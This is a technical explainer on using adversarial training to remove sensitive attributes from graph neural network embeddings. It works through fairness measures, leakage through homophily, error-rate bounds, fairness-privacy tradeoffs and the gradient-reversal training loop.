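# Adversarial Removal of Sensitive Attributes from Graph Neural Network Embeddings, and What Still Leaks

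## Why a graph neural network learns an attribute it was not given

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people joined by friendships, bank accounts joined by transfers, or atoms joined by chemical bonds. It turns each member of the network into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding, which a simpler model then uses to predict something about the member. A GNN computes the embedding from the member's own record and the records of the members linked to it, whereas most models would use only the member's own. Including the linked records usually improves the predictions, but it can also encode facts in the embedding that nobody supplied.

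The operator of a social network might want to predict each user's field of work without letting region affect the predictions. An engineer deletes the region column from the profiles and trains a GNN on the remaining data, which includes age, hobbies, education, and who is friends with whom. The model still assigns users in one region to a given field of work noticeably more often than users in another, and an outsider with access to the embeddings can make a good guess at where someone lives.

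A graph neural network can learn a user's region in two ways without being given it. Another feature may correlate with region, as skiing does where one region has mountains. Friends also tend to live near each other, so a user's friends reveal the region. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) emphasize the second route in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*: when links mostly stay within a group, each round of mixing between neighbors reinforces signals associated with that group, even if the features never included the group.

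### One round of averaging by hand

A graph consists of nodes (here, users) and links between them. Each node has features, the columns of its record. The sensitive attribute, written s, is the property the designer wants to keep out of the embeddings, and a proxy is a permitted feature that correlates with it. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share an attribute. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) gives the two usual measures of homophily for class labels, which also work for a sensitive attribute. Edge homophily is the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class. Node homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have its class, averaged over all nodes.

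The mixing step is called message passing. In the general form that Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, set out, the vector of node v after round k is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours and the starting vector is just v's features. The vector after the last round is the embedding, written z in what follows. After one round a node's vector depends on its friends, after two rounds on friends of friends. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points to two properties that set this apart from an ordinary neural network: the order of the neighbours makes no difference, and every node uses the same update rule, so one trained model works on a graph of any size.

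A small example shows how this applies to region. Users A, B and C live in the north, and D, E and F in the south. The only feature is whether a user lists skiing as a hobby (1) or not (0). A, B and C are all friends with each other, and so are D, E and F. The only other friendship is between C and D, so six of the seven links stay within a region, an edge homophily of 0.86. The update replaces each user's value with the unweighted average of their own value and their friends' values.

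| User | Region | Skiing | Average over | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | 1 | A, B, C | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| B | north | 1 | A, B, C | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| C | north | 0 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| D | south | 1 | C, D, E, F | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| E | south | 0 | D, E, F | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| F | south | 0 | D, E, F | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Skiing is at first a weak proxy for region. Guessing "north" for skiers and "south" for everyone else is right for four users and wrong for two (C, a northerner who does not ski, and D, a southerner who does). After one round, every northerner scores above one half and every southerner below it, so guessing "north" for scores above one half is right for all six. The calculation did not use the region column. C does not ski but has a high score because all three of C's friends do, and two of them are northerners. A second round moves C and D closer together, to 0.58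 and 0.42, but all six users stay on the correct side of one half.

A real GNN does somewhat more than average. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common design and the one in most experiments below, each round computes

$$H^{(k)} = \sigma(\tilde{A} H^{(k-1)} W^{(k)})$$

The rows of H are the node vectors, and Ã is the table of links, with each node also linked to itself and each entry scaled down for nodes with many links. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Multiplying by Ã still does the averaging. Training determines which features the weights emphasise, and the formula allows them to use region if it helps with the main task. The report later explains why averaging strengthens a weak proxy in general, and by how much.

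### Three measures

Two of the standard measures look at the predictions. Let ŷ be the model's prediction, with 1 for the positive class, and y the true answer. The statistical parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta SP = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

Here r₀ and r₁ are the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Suppose the model puts 40 of 100 northerners in the positive class and 30 of 100 southerners. Then ΔSP is 10 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison but counts only people who truly belong to the positive class:

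$$\Delta EO = |t_0 - t_1|, \qquad t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=g)$$

Here t₀ and t₁ are the shares of those people in each group whom the model correctly identifies. If 50 people in each region truly belong to the positive class, and the model correctly identifies 35 of the northerners and 25 of the southerners, the rates are 70% and 50% and ΔEO is 20 points. ΔSP can fall to zero without changing ΔEO. If the model wrongly puts ten more southerners in the positive class, both regions have 40 positive predictions and ΔSP is zero, but ΔEO is still 20 points.

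A useless model can also get a ΔSP of zero by giving everyone the same answer, and an accurate model can have a large ΔSP. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of American basketball and baseball players in which the task is to predict the sport and the sensitive attribute is race. By their counts, about 92% of one racial group play the same sport, compared with about 7% of the other group, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 85 percentage points.

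The third measure, AUC, is for models that output a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can measure performance on the main task or how well something reveals the sensitive attribute. In the six-user example, "north" is the positive class and the skiing value is the score. There are nine pairs of one northerner and one southerner. Before averaging, the northerner scores higher in four pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. After averaging, the northerner scores higher in all nine, so the AUC is 1.

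### Do links add bias in real data?

*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) reports the comparison that most later work cites, as groundwork for its own method, FairGNN. Dai and Wang assembled three datasets that have since become standard. Two contain anonymised 2012 profiles from Pokec, the most popular social network in Slovakia. Each covers users from the two major regions of one province, which *FairGC* (2026), a later study that reuses the data, identifies as Žilina for Pokec-z and Nitra for Pokec-n. The task is to predict a user's field of work. Region is the sensitive attribute, standing in for one that the law might protect, such as race. The third dataset covers 403 NBA players, linked through their relationships on Twitter. The task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute is whether he is American or from overseas.

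Pokec is highly homophilous by region. Pokec-z has 67,797 users and 882,765 links, of which 842,961 (about 95%) stay within a region. Given the sizes of the two regions, the figure would be only about 54% if users made friends without regard to region. In Pokec-n, 96% of links stay within a region. The NBA graph is less homophilous, with 73% of its links staying within a group, compared with about 61% expected by chance.

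Dai and Wang then compared a model that ignores the links with two that use them. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that predicts from each user's features alone. The other two were a GCN and a graph attention network, which is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. All three had labels for only 500 Pokec users, or 100 players. Region was available for just 200 Pokec users, so it could not be an ordinary input column. On Pokec-z, ΔSP was 3.8 points for the MLP, 9.9 for the GCN and 9.1 for the attention network, averaged over five runs with errors of about one point. The GNNs were also more accurate (about 70% against 65%).

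They also tested an intermediate model, an MLP with extra features from DeepWalk, which describes each node only by its position in the graph. The model's ΔSP on Pokec-z was 6.9. It does no message passing, so the pattern of friendships can widen the gap without message passing.

A wider gap in predictions is still only indirect evidence about embeddings, because links can cause a gap without revealing anyone's group. In one of Qian and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the four combinations of group and label are about equally common, so the label is unrelated to the group. But nodes with a negative label connect to their own kind twice as often in one group as in the other. A GCN correctly classifies 95% of the negatives in the better-connected group but only 79% in the other, which therefore has more false positives. ΔSP is 11 points, compared with less than 2 for an MLP on the same data.

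Dai and Wang found more direct evidence in another experiment on Pokec-z, where they trained models to predict region itself. An MLP that used only the profile features reached an AUC of 0.69, and a GCN that also used the friendship links reached 0.80. The profiles therefore contain proxies for region, and the friendships account for the increase in AUC.

### How well the 2021 result has held up

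Qian and colleagues re-ran the comparison in 2024 and found the same effect, but weaker. The table shows both sets of results in percentage points.

| Dataset | Measure | MLP, 2021 | GCN, 2021 | MLP, 2024 | GCN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | ΔSP | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.76 | 4.76 |
| Pokec-z | ΔEO | 2.2 | 9.1 | 1.90 | 5.05 |
| Pokec-n | ΔSP | 3.3 | 9.6 | 6.57 | 7.84 |
| Pokec-n | ΔEO | 7.1 | 12.8 | 8.67 | 11.64 |
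| NBA | ΔSP | 6.0 | 7.9 | 4.00 | 2.03 |
| NBA | ΔEO | 6.1 | 17.8 | 0.78 | 3.32 |

Qian and colleagues concluded that bias from the links is "not distinctly apparent" on Pokec-z and NBA. That is reasonable for ΔSP, which is even lower for the GCN on NBA. But ΔEO is higher for the GCN on all three datasets in both years.

Part of the drop in size probably comes from how the 2024 study chose which version of each model to report. Training produces a new version at every pass through the data. Qian and colleagues discarded versions whose accuracy on held-out data was too far below the best, then reported the one with the smallest fairness gaps. When they applied three selection rules from earlier work to one fairness method on a credit dataset, its ΔSP was 2.58, 8.16 or 5.55, depending on the rule.

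Recent work still finds gaps in plain GNNs on these data. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) reports a ΔSP of 7.5 points for a GCN on Pokec-z. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) reports 5.2 points on Pokec-z and 6.6 on Pokec-n for APPNP, a GNN that runs an MLP on the features and then spreads its outputs along the links. Neither result shows whether the links cause the gaps, because showing that requires a comparison with a model that doesn't use links.

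*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) compares a GCN with models that ignore the links, and its results are mixed. It uses reduced versions of the Pokec samples, with 6,185 and 7,659 users and about 95% of links within a region. On Pokec-n, the GCN had a ΔSP of 9.74 and an MLP 0.74, but logistic regression, which also ignores the links, had 8.73. On Pokec-z, logistic regression had 6.21 and the GCN 2.33. The errors on these figures run from about three to five points, so most of the differences could be noise. On the NBA dataset, the GCN had a ΔSP of zero only because it put every player in the same class, so that result doesn't help. Averaged over all five datasets in the paper, the MLP and the GCN were nearly equal (8.47 and 8.57).

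The direction of the effect reported in 2021 has therefore held up better than its size. On Pokec, the links usually add to the gap. The increase ranges from one to six points in the two studies with small errors, and it depends on which models are chosen and which version of them is reported. The evidence that links help a model predict region is firmer, though it rests on a single experiment.

Adversarial removal trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the GNN's embeddings, and at the same time trains the GNN to do its main task while making the adversary fail. If the adversary ends up no better than guessing, the hope is that the attribute is gone from the embeddings and that predictions computed from them can no longer depend on it.

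## What removal should achieve and what it must cost

People who remove an attribute from embeddings usually want one or more of three things:

- **Equal decisions.** A particular classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, so ΔSP = 0.
- **Independence.** The embedding z has the same distribution in both groups, so z on its own gives no clue about s.
- **Protection.** Somebody who wants to learn a user's s, and uses whatever they can get hold of, does no better than they would have done without the model.

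Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, describe a typical threat to the third goal. Users' devices send data to a central server, and an eavesdropper who intercepts the embeddings tries to work out each user's age, gender or income. The eavesdropper doesn't know the encoder's parameters. Liao and colleagues measure the danger by the attacker's advantage:

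$$\text{Adv} = \max_f \big|P(f(z)=1 \mid s=1) - P(f(z)=1 \mid s=0)\big|$$

Here f is any rule that turns an embedding into a yes-or-no guess. Adv ranges from 0, when no rule beats random guessing, to 1, when some rule is almost always right. The best rule's balanced accuracy (the share of correct guesses in each group, averaged over the two groups) is ½(1 + Adv), so an advantage of 0.2 means a balanced accuracy of 60%.

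### Independence gives equal decisions, but not the reverse

Suppose for simplicity that z takes finitely many values, and let h(z) be the probability that a classifier gives a positive prediction for z. The rate of positive predictions in group g is

$$r_g = \sum_z P(z \mid s=g)\, h(z)$$

If z is independent of s, then P(z | s=0) = P(z | s=1) for every z, so the two sums agree term by term and ΔSP = 0. This holds for any classifier h, including one trained years later for another task or one deliberately trained to discriminate.

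An approximate version also holds, because every classifier is a yes-or-no rule on z, so Adv is the largest ΔSP that any classifier on the embeddings can have. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a tight bound of this kind. If the best possible guesser of region has a balanced accuracy of 60%, no classifier on those embeddings can have a ΔSP above 20 percentage points.

A classifier can have a ΔSP of zero even when its embeddings reveal the sensitive attribute. Let z = (s, t), where s is the user's region and t is 1 for half the users in each region and 0 for the rest. If the current classifier outputs t, its ΔSP is zero, but another classifier on the same embeddings could output s and have a ΔSP of 100 points. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also notes that fair results in one task don't show that the embeddings are unbiased.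 It adds that correcting the predictions afterwards can produce fair results without changing the embeddings.

Even if an embedding is independent of a sensitive attribute, an attacker can sometimes recover the attribute by combining the embedding with other information. Suppose half the users in each region ski, and the embedding is a single bit that is 1 for northern skiers and southern non-skiers and 0 for everyone else. Half of each region has a 1, so the bit is independent of region. But anyone who also knows whether a user skis can work out the region exactly. For the same reason, the guarantee of equal decisions no longer holds if a classifier takes the original profile as a second input.

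Attackers can easily get other information about the people in a graph. Most friends in Pokec-z live in the same region, so an attacker who knows where one friend lives can usually guess where the other does. Liao and colleagues found that, in a model of film ratings without any defence, an attacker could also infer a user's attributes from the embeddings of the user's neighbours. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) infers several sensitive attributes at once from other graphs that an attacker can obtain. It doesn't query any model, so cleaning one company's embeddings can't stop this attack.

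### Why independence does not settle equal opportunity

Independence fixes the overall rate of positive predictions, but not who receives them, and ΔEO depends on who does.

Suppose 60 of 100 northerners and 30 of 100 southerners belong to the positive class. The embedding is again one bit, which the classifier outputs as its prediction. The same number of people in each region have a 1, and the 1s go first to people in the positive class. The table shows three possibilities.

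| People with a 1, in each region | True positives found, north | True positives found, south | ΔEO (points) | False positives, south | Errors, north | Errors, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 50 | 0 of 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 | 15 of 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 30 of 70 | 0 | 30 |

The embedding is independent of region in every row, yet ΔEO ranges from 0 to 50 points. It reaches zero in the last row only because 43% of southerners in the negative class get a positive prediction, compared with none of the northerners in that class.

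Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that some such difference is unavoidable. Write p for a group's base rate (the share who truly belong to the positive class), t for its true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate. For a yes-or-no classifier, their central identity becomes

$$r_0 - r_1 = p_0(t_0 - t_1) + (1-p_0)(f_0 - f_1) + (p_0 - p_1)(t_1 - f_1)$$

Independence makes the left side zero. If both groups also have the same t and the same f, only the last term remains. If the base rates differ, t₁ must then equal f₁, so the classifier picks people in the positive class at the same rate as people outside it. So when base rates differ, a useful classifier on independent embeddings must differ between the groups in its true-positive rate, its false-positive rate, or both.

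In the approximate version, t − f in either group is at most the sum of ΔSP and the larger of the two gaps (in t and in f), divided by the difference in base rates. Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair encoder, one of them adversarial, on income and reoffending data. Most fell well short of the bound, keeping less predictive signal than their remaining unfairness would have allowed.

### The "ignore my gender" button

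Although independence is neither necessary for equal decisions nor sufficient for the other goals, Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, give a reason to aim for it based on what a user would expect. If a film site has a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies", a user who presses it expects recommendations that don't depend on gender in any way. The site may have to score millions of user–film pairs, too many to check one by one. But if the scores depend on the user only through the user's embedding, making the embedding independent of gender makes every score independent of gender too. Bose and Hamilton therefore ask for zero mutual information between z and s, which is equivalent to independence.

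They also want users to be able to remove several attributes at once, such as age and gender. They note that making embeddings independent of each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness for combined groups such as older women.

However, the user expects the same recommendations they would have received with a different gender, and the argument doesn't establish this. Independence is a property of groups and guarantees nothing about how an individual's recommendations would change. In the skiing example, the embedding is independent of region, yet moving a user from north to south without changing their hobby flips the embedding. The button only ensures that women as a group and men as a group get the same mix of recommendations.

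Wang and colleagues raise two objections to pursuing independence with an adversary, which they call a discriminator. The first is that the discriminator's failure is "only a necessary condition" for unbiased embeddings. No discriminator can predict the sensitive attribute from independent embeddings, but a particular discriminator may fail just because it is too weak. Suppose an embedding's two coordinates are whether the user skis and the matching bit from the earlier example. Together they determine region exactly. Yet a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, does no better than chance, while a small neural network would predict region easily.

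Bose and Hamilton show that the mutual information between the embeddings and the sensitive attribute goes to zero if the encoder and the adversary both have enough capacity, the adversary always trains to its optimum, and the trade-off weight λ grows without limit. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

The second objection is that the constraint usually makes the embeddings less useful. Wang and colleagues point out that random embeddings satisfy it perfectly, and Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that giving every user the same embedding does too. Poor training may cause some of the drop in usefulness, but some is unavoidable when the base rates differ.

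### The price in errors

Suppose again that the true rates are 0.6 in the north and 0.3 in the south, and that a classifier uses only independent embeddings. It must then give positive predictions at a single rate r in both regions. If a region's rate of positive predictions differs from its true rate, at least that share of its people must have received a wrong prediction. Writing e₀ and e₁ for the two error rates,

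$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |0.6 - r| + |r - 0.3| \;\ge\; 0.3$$

The last step holds because going from 0.6 to 0.3 by way of r can't be shorter than going directly. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that, in general, the errors sum to at least the difference in base rates, and that no better bound is possible in general. All three rows of the table above reach this bound, with errors of 30 + 0, 15 + 15 and 0 + 30 per hundred.

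At least one group therefore has an error rate of 0.15 or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the same corollary for fair representations. In Qian and colleagues' sports dataset, where the base rates are about 92% and 7%, the same reasoning gives at least one racial group an error rate above 40%. The derivation uses only ΔSP = 0, so the bound comes from equalising the decisions and applies even if the embeddings are unchanged.

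Overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in a small group. If only a tenth of the users are southerners, the classifier in the last row is wrong about just 3% of all users, but about 30% of southerners. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would choose that row, even though all of its errors are about southerners.

The bound also does not predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose when the attribute is removed. A classifier that already makes many errors may be able to equalise its decisions by making different errors rather than more errors. Zhao and Gordon tested this on records of adults from the 1994 US census, using an ordinary neural network with no graph. The task was to predict an income of at least $50,000, which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had. They trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict gender, and varied the adversary's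 weight. The last column gives the floor from their version of the bound for roughly equal decisions, which is the difference in base rates minus ΔSP. All figures except the weights are in percentage points.

| Adversary's weight | ΔSP | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

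Cutting ΔSP from 18.9 to 3.2 added only 2 points to the summed errors. Cutting it by a further 0.4 added 6.5 points, far more than the rise in the floor. Most of that 6.5-point increase therefore came from factors that the theorem doesn't capture, such as the difficulty of training with a large weight. The audits discussed later examine what graph models lose in practice.

### The general bound

Embeddings are never perfectly independent in practice, so Liao and colleagues give a bound that depends on how different the two groups' embeddings still are. In this report's notation,

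$$\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 \;\ge\; \delta - C \cdot W_1(Z_0, Z_1) \;\ge\; \delta - 2RC \cdot \text{Adv}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- ε₀ and ε₁ are the classifier's errors on the main task in the two groups. Liao and colleagues measure them by cross-entropy, a standard training loss that is at least as large as the error rate.
- δ is the difference in base rates, 0.3 in the example.
- Z₀ and Z₁ are the distributions of the embeddings in the two groups.
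- W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which somebody would have to move one group's embeddings to make their distribution match the other's.
- C limits how sharply the classifier reacts. If two embeddings are a distance d apart, its outputs for them differ by at most C·d.
- R is the length of the longest possible embedding, so no two embeddings are more than 2R apart.
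- Adv is the attacker's advantage, here taken over all possible yes-or-no rules.

The proof follows the earlier derivation, except that the two groups' average outputs can now differ by up to C·W₁, which lowers the floor by at most that much. If C·W₁ is 0.1 in the example, the errors still sum to at least 0.2. For the error over the whole population, Liao and colleagues multiply the floor by the smaller group's share. With a tenth of the users in the south and fully independent embeddings, that gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, the same 3% as before.

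Zhao and Gordon prove a floor of δ − Adv, which needs neither R nor C. If a classifier's outputs range from 0 to 1, 2RC must be at least 1, so Liao and colleagues' second floor is never higher than δ − Adv. Their first floor, which uses the Wasserstein distance, can be much higher. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 0.001 × s and the others are independent of region. An attacker can recover s perfectly from that coordinate, so Adv is 1 and the floor of δ − Adv is useless. But W₁ is only 0.001, so a classifier with C = 1 can make almost no use of the coordinate, and its errors sum to at least 0.299.

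This also means a small Wasserstein distance is no evidence of protection, since the attacker can multiply the coordinate by 1,000. Liao and colleagues prove that a small distance forces attackers to make errors, but their proof covers only attackers whose rules have a similar limit on sharpness.

### Do fairness measures protect the attribute or expose it?

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) argue in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* that fairness and privacy go together. They consider an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, the attacker's best balanced accuracy is exactly ½(1 + ΔSP), which is no better than chance when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. If the outputs are scores, the attacker does no better than chance if and only if the scores are independent of s.

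In tests on census, criminal-justice, medical and face data, two fairness methods, one of them adversarial, reduced the accuracy of attacks on race and sex to about 50%. The protection also reduced the models' own accuracy. With the non-adversarial method, it fell by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data.

Aalmoes and colleagues found that equalised odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, did not stop the attack, because groups with different base rates can still receive positive predictions at different rates. For example, if the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, and both groups have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the classifier gives positive predictions to 58% of one group and 34% of the other. An attacker who guesses the group from the prediction then has a balanced accuracy of 62%.

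Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, started from a contrary finding by Chang and Shokri, who had worked mostly with decision trees. Chang and Shokri found that fairness constraints made it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Tian and colleagues attacked image classifiers to infer both this and the sensitive attribute. In their main test, the classifier predicts whether a celebrity is smiling, the attacker tries to infer gender, and the training photographs are split 9 to 1 between the genders. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

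| What the attacker has | From output scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The original, biased model | 56.5 | 83.4 |
| The fairer model | 47.5 | 82.9 |
| Both models | 75.2 | 87.6 |

The first column agrees with Aalmoes and colleagues as long as the attacker has only one model. The second column is a real-world version of the two-coordinate example. The fairness method, which blends training examples from the two groups, cut the gap in equalised odds from 21.7 to 5.6 points, but the embeddings revealed gender almost as well as before. Because the method was not designed to make embeddings independent of gender, the result doesn't show that adversarial removal fails. It shows only that fairer predictions are no evidence that embeddings leak less.

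The last row shows the new threat. The fairness measure changes the two groups' scores in different ways, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their gender. An attacker could get both sets of scores by recording a service's outputs before and after an update, or by reporting the bias and waiting for the company to fix it. Tian and colleagues suggest publishing only the fairer model's results, releasing labels without scores, or adding noise during training. With noise, the attack that used both models fell to 57.3% when it used scores and 67.1% when it used embeddings, but performance on the main task also dropped somewhat.

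The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Aalmoes and colleagues' theorems cover one model's outputs, and Tian and colleagues' results don't contradict them. The risk is higher when an attacker can compare two versions of a model or see the embeddings, which companies often store and share so that several teams can build on them.

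## Training an encoder against an adversary

Training an encoder to make its embeddings independent of s requires a measure of how much they still reveal about s and a way to tell how each encoder weight affects that measure. Adversarial training gets both from the adversary, a second neural network that takes an embedding and estimates the probability that s = 1.

The method is older than its use on graphs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained an image generator against a network that learned to tell its images from real ones. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used an adversary that predicts the kind of image to help classifiers trained on one kind, such as synthetic digits, work on another, such as photographed house numbers. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and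 Storkey, 2015) had the adversary predict a sensitive attribute instead. Bose and Hamilton applied the idea to graph embeddings in 2019, although their encoders learned a separate vector for each node and did no message passing. In 2021, Liao and colleagues and Dai and Wang trained GNNs this way.

### The objective

Let g be the encoder, which produces the embeddings z, let h be the task head, which turns an embedding into a prediction for the main task, and let f be the adversary. The objective is

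$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{f}\ \ L_{\text{task}}(h(z)) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(f(z))$$

Both losses are usually cross-entropy, the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to the right answer). The adversary's loss has a minus sign in front of it, so the adversary makes the whole expression larger by making its own loss smaller. The encoder is trained to make the expression smaller, by lowering the task loss and raising the adversary's. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 2, a change to the encoder that adds 0.1 to the adversary's loss lowers the whole expression if it adds less than 0.2 to the task loss.

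Papers differ in the sign they give the adversary's term. Edwards and Storkey define it as the negative of the cross-entropy and add it to the task loss, as does *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022). Dai and Wang define the term in the same negative form but subtract it in their final objective. Coding Dai and Wang's two formulas literally would train the adversary to mispredict the attribute and the encoder to reveal it, so the term in their final objective has to mean the ordinary cross-entropy.

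### What the best adversary measures

Suppose the two groups are the same size and z takes finitely many values. Write p₁(z) and p₀(z) for the share of each group that has embedding z. The adversary's score, which is −2 times its loss, is

$$V(f) = \sum_z \big[\,p_1(z)\log f(z) + p_0(z)\log(1-f(z))\,\big]$$

The adversary can choose f(z) separately for each z, so each term has its own maximum. Setting the derivative p₁/f − p₀/(1−f) to zero gives

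$$f^*(z) = \frac{p_1(z)}{p_1(z)+p_0(z)}$$

The best adversary simply reports what fraction of the people with that embedding belong to group 1. Now let m = (p₀ + p₁)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Then f* = ½ · p₁/m, and 1 − f* = ½ · p₀/m. Each group contributes a −log 2 from the factor of one half, which leaves

$$V(f^*) = -\log 4 + \sum_z p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{m} + \sum_z p_0 \log\frac{p_0}{m} = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JS}(p_0, p_1)$$

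JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, half the sum of the two remaining terms. It measures how far the groups' distributions are from their average. It lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.693), as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes. It is 0 only if the groups have identical distributions, and log 2 if no embedding occurs in both. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the result for generated and real images, and Dai and Wang restated it for node embeddings.

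The lowest loss an adversary can reach is log 2 − JS. If the adversary is always optimal, the encoder therefore minimises L_task + λ · JS, up to a constant.

For example, suppose the embedding is a single bit, equal to 1 for 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners. The best adversary says "north" with probability 0.8 when it sees a 1 and 0.2 when it sees a 0. The average distribution is half ones and half zeros, so

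$$\text{JS} = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

Both groups contribute the same amount, so halving the sum gives 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The adversary's loss is 0.693 − 0.193 = 0.500, and V is about −1.00, compared with −1.39 for an adversary that can only guess.

When the groups are equal in size, JS is also the mutual information between z and s, which Bose and Hamilton want to bring to zero. When the groups are unequal, the mutual information is instead a weighted version of the divergence, which *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) sets out. The loss of a guessing adversary changes too. About 65% of the users in Pokec-z live in one region, so an adversary that learns nothing from the embeddings can reach a loss of 0.649 just by knowing the proportions. An engineer should compare the adversary's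 loss on that dataset with 0.649, not with 0.693, the value for equal groups.

Liao and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty to derive a minimum error rate for attackers. If H is the uncertainty about s, in bits, that remains once z is known, every attacker who sees only z is wrong at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. In the example H is 0.72, so the error rate is at least 12%. The best attacker actually errs 20% of the time. The bound is lower because of a simplification at the end of their proof, and its exact form gives 20%.

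### Why a finite λ leaves something behind

If the bit's frequencies are (1 + d)/2 in the north and (1 − d)/2 in the south, then d is the attacker's advantage. For small d, the divergence is about d²/2. Reducing d from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the divergence by 0.173, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0 lowers the divergence by only 0.020.

The floor on errors from the previous section, in contrast, falls by one unit for each unit of advantage d. When the main task is related to region, a slight leak can therefore improve the predictions in proportion to d, while the penalty grows only with d². If the task loss falls by c for each unit of d, the encoder minimises −cd + λd²/2, which is smallest at d = c/λ, so doubling λ halves the leak but does not remove it. This is only a sketch, since the true curve depends on the data, but it explains why Bose and Hamilton's theorem requires λ to grow without limit.

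### The training loop

With alternating updates, training repeats four steps:

1. Run the GNN over the graph to get the embeddings.
2. Hold the encoder fixed. Let the adversary predict s from the embeddings, and adjust its weights to lower L_adv. Do this k times.
3. Hold the adversary fixed. Compute L_task − λ · L_adv, and adjust the encoder and the task head to lower it.
4. Go back to step 1, until the main task stops improving on held-out data or the time runs out.

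Step 2 can reuse the same embeddings k times, so extra adversary steps take little compute compared with another pass over a large graph. After training, the designer discards the adversary and freezes the encoder.

Gradient reversal does the same work in one step. Training software computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it works backwards from the output to the input. Ganin and colleagues place a special layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward, the layer passes the embedding through unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient. In the version that first introduced it, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. The loop becomes:

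1. Run the GNN, and give the embeddings to the task head directly and to the adversary through the reversal layer.
2. Add the two losses and compute all the gradients in one backward pass.
3. Move every weight against the gradient it received.

The adversary's own weights get the true gradient, so it improves. The encoder's weights get a flipped one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

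Here θ is an encoder weight and μ is the learning rate. Suppose the task gradient for one weight is 0.3, the adversary's is 0.2, and λ is 2. The combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the weight rises. Both losses then rise, the task's by more, but the objective falls because it subtracts twice the adversary's loss. Without the reversal layer, the gradient would be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the update would lower the adversary's loss.

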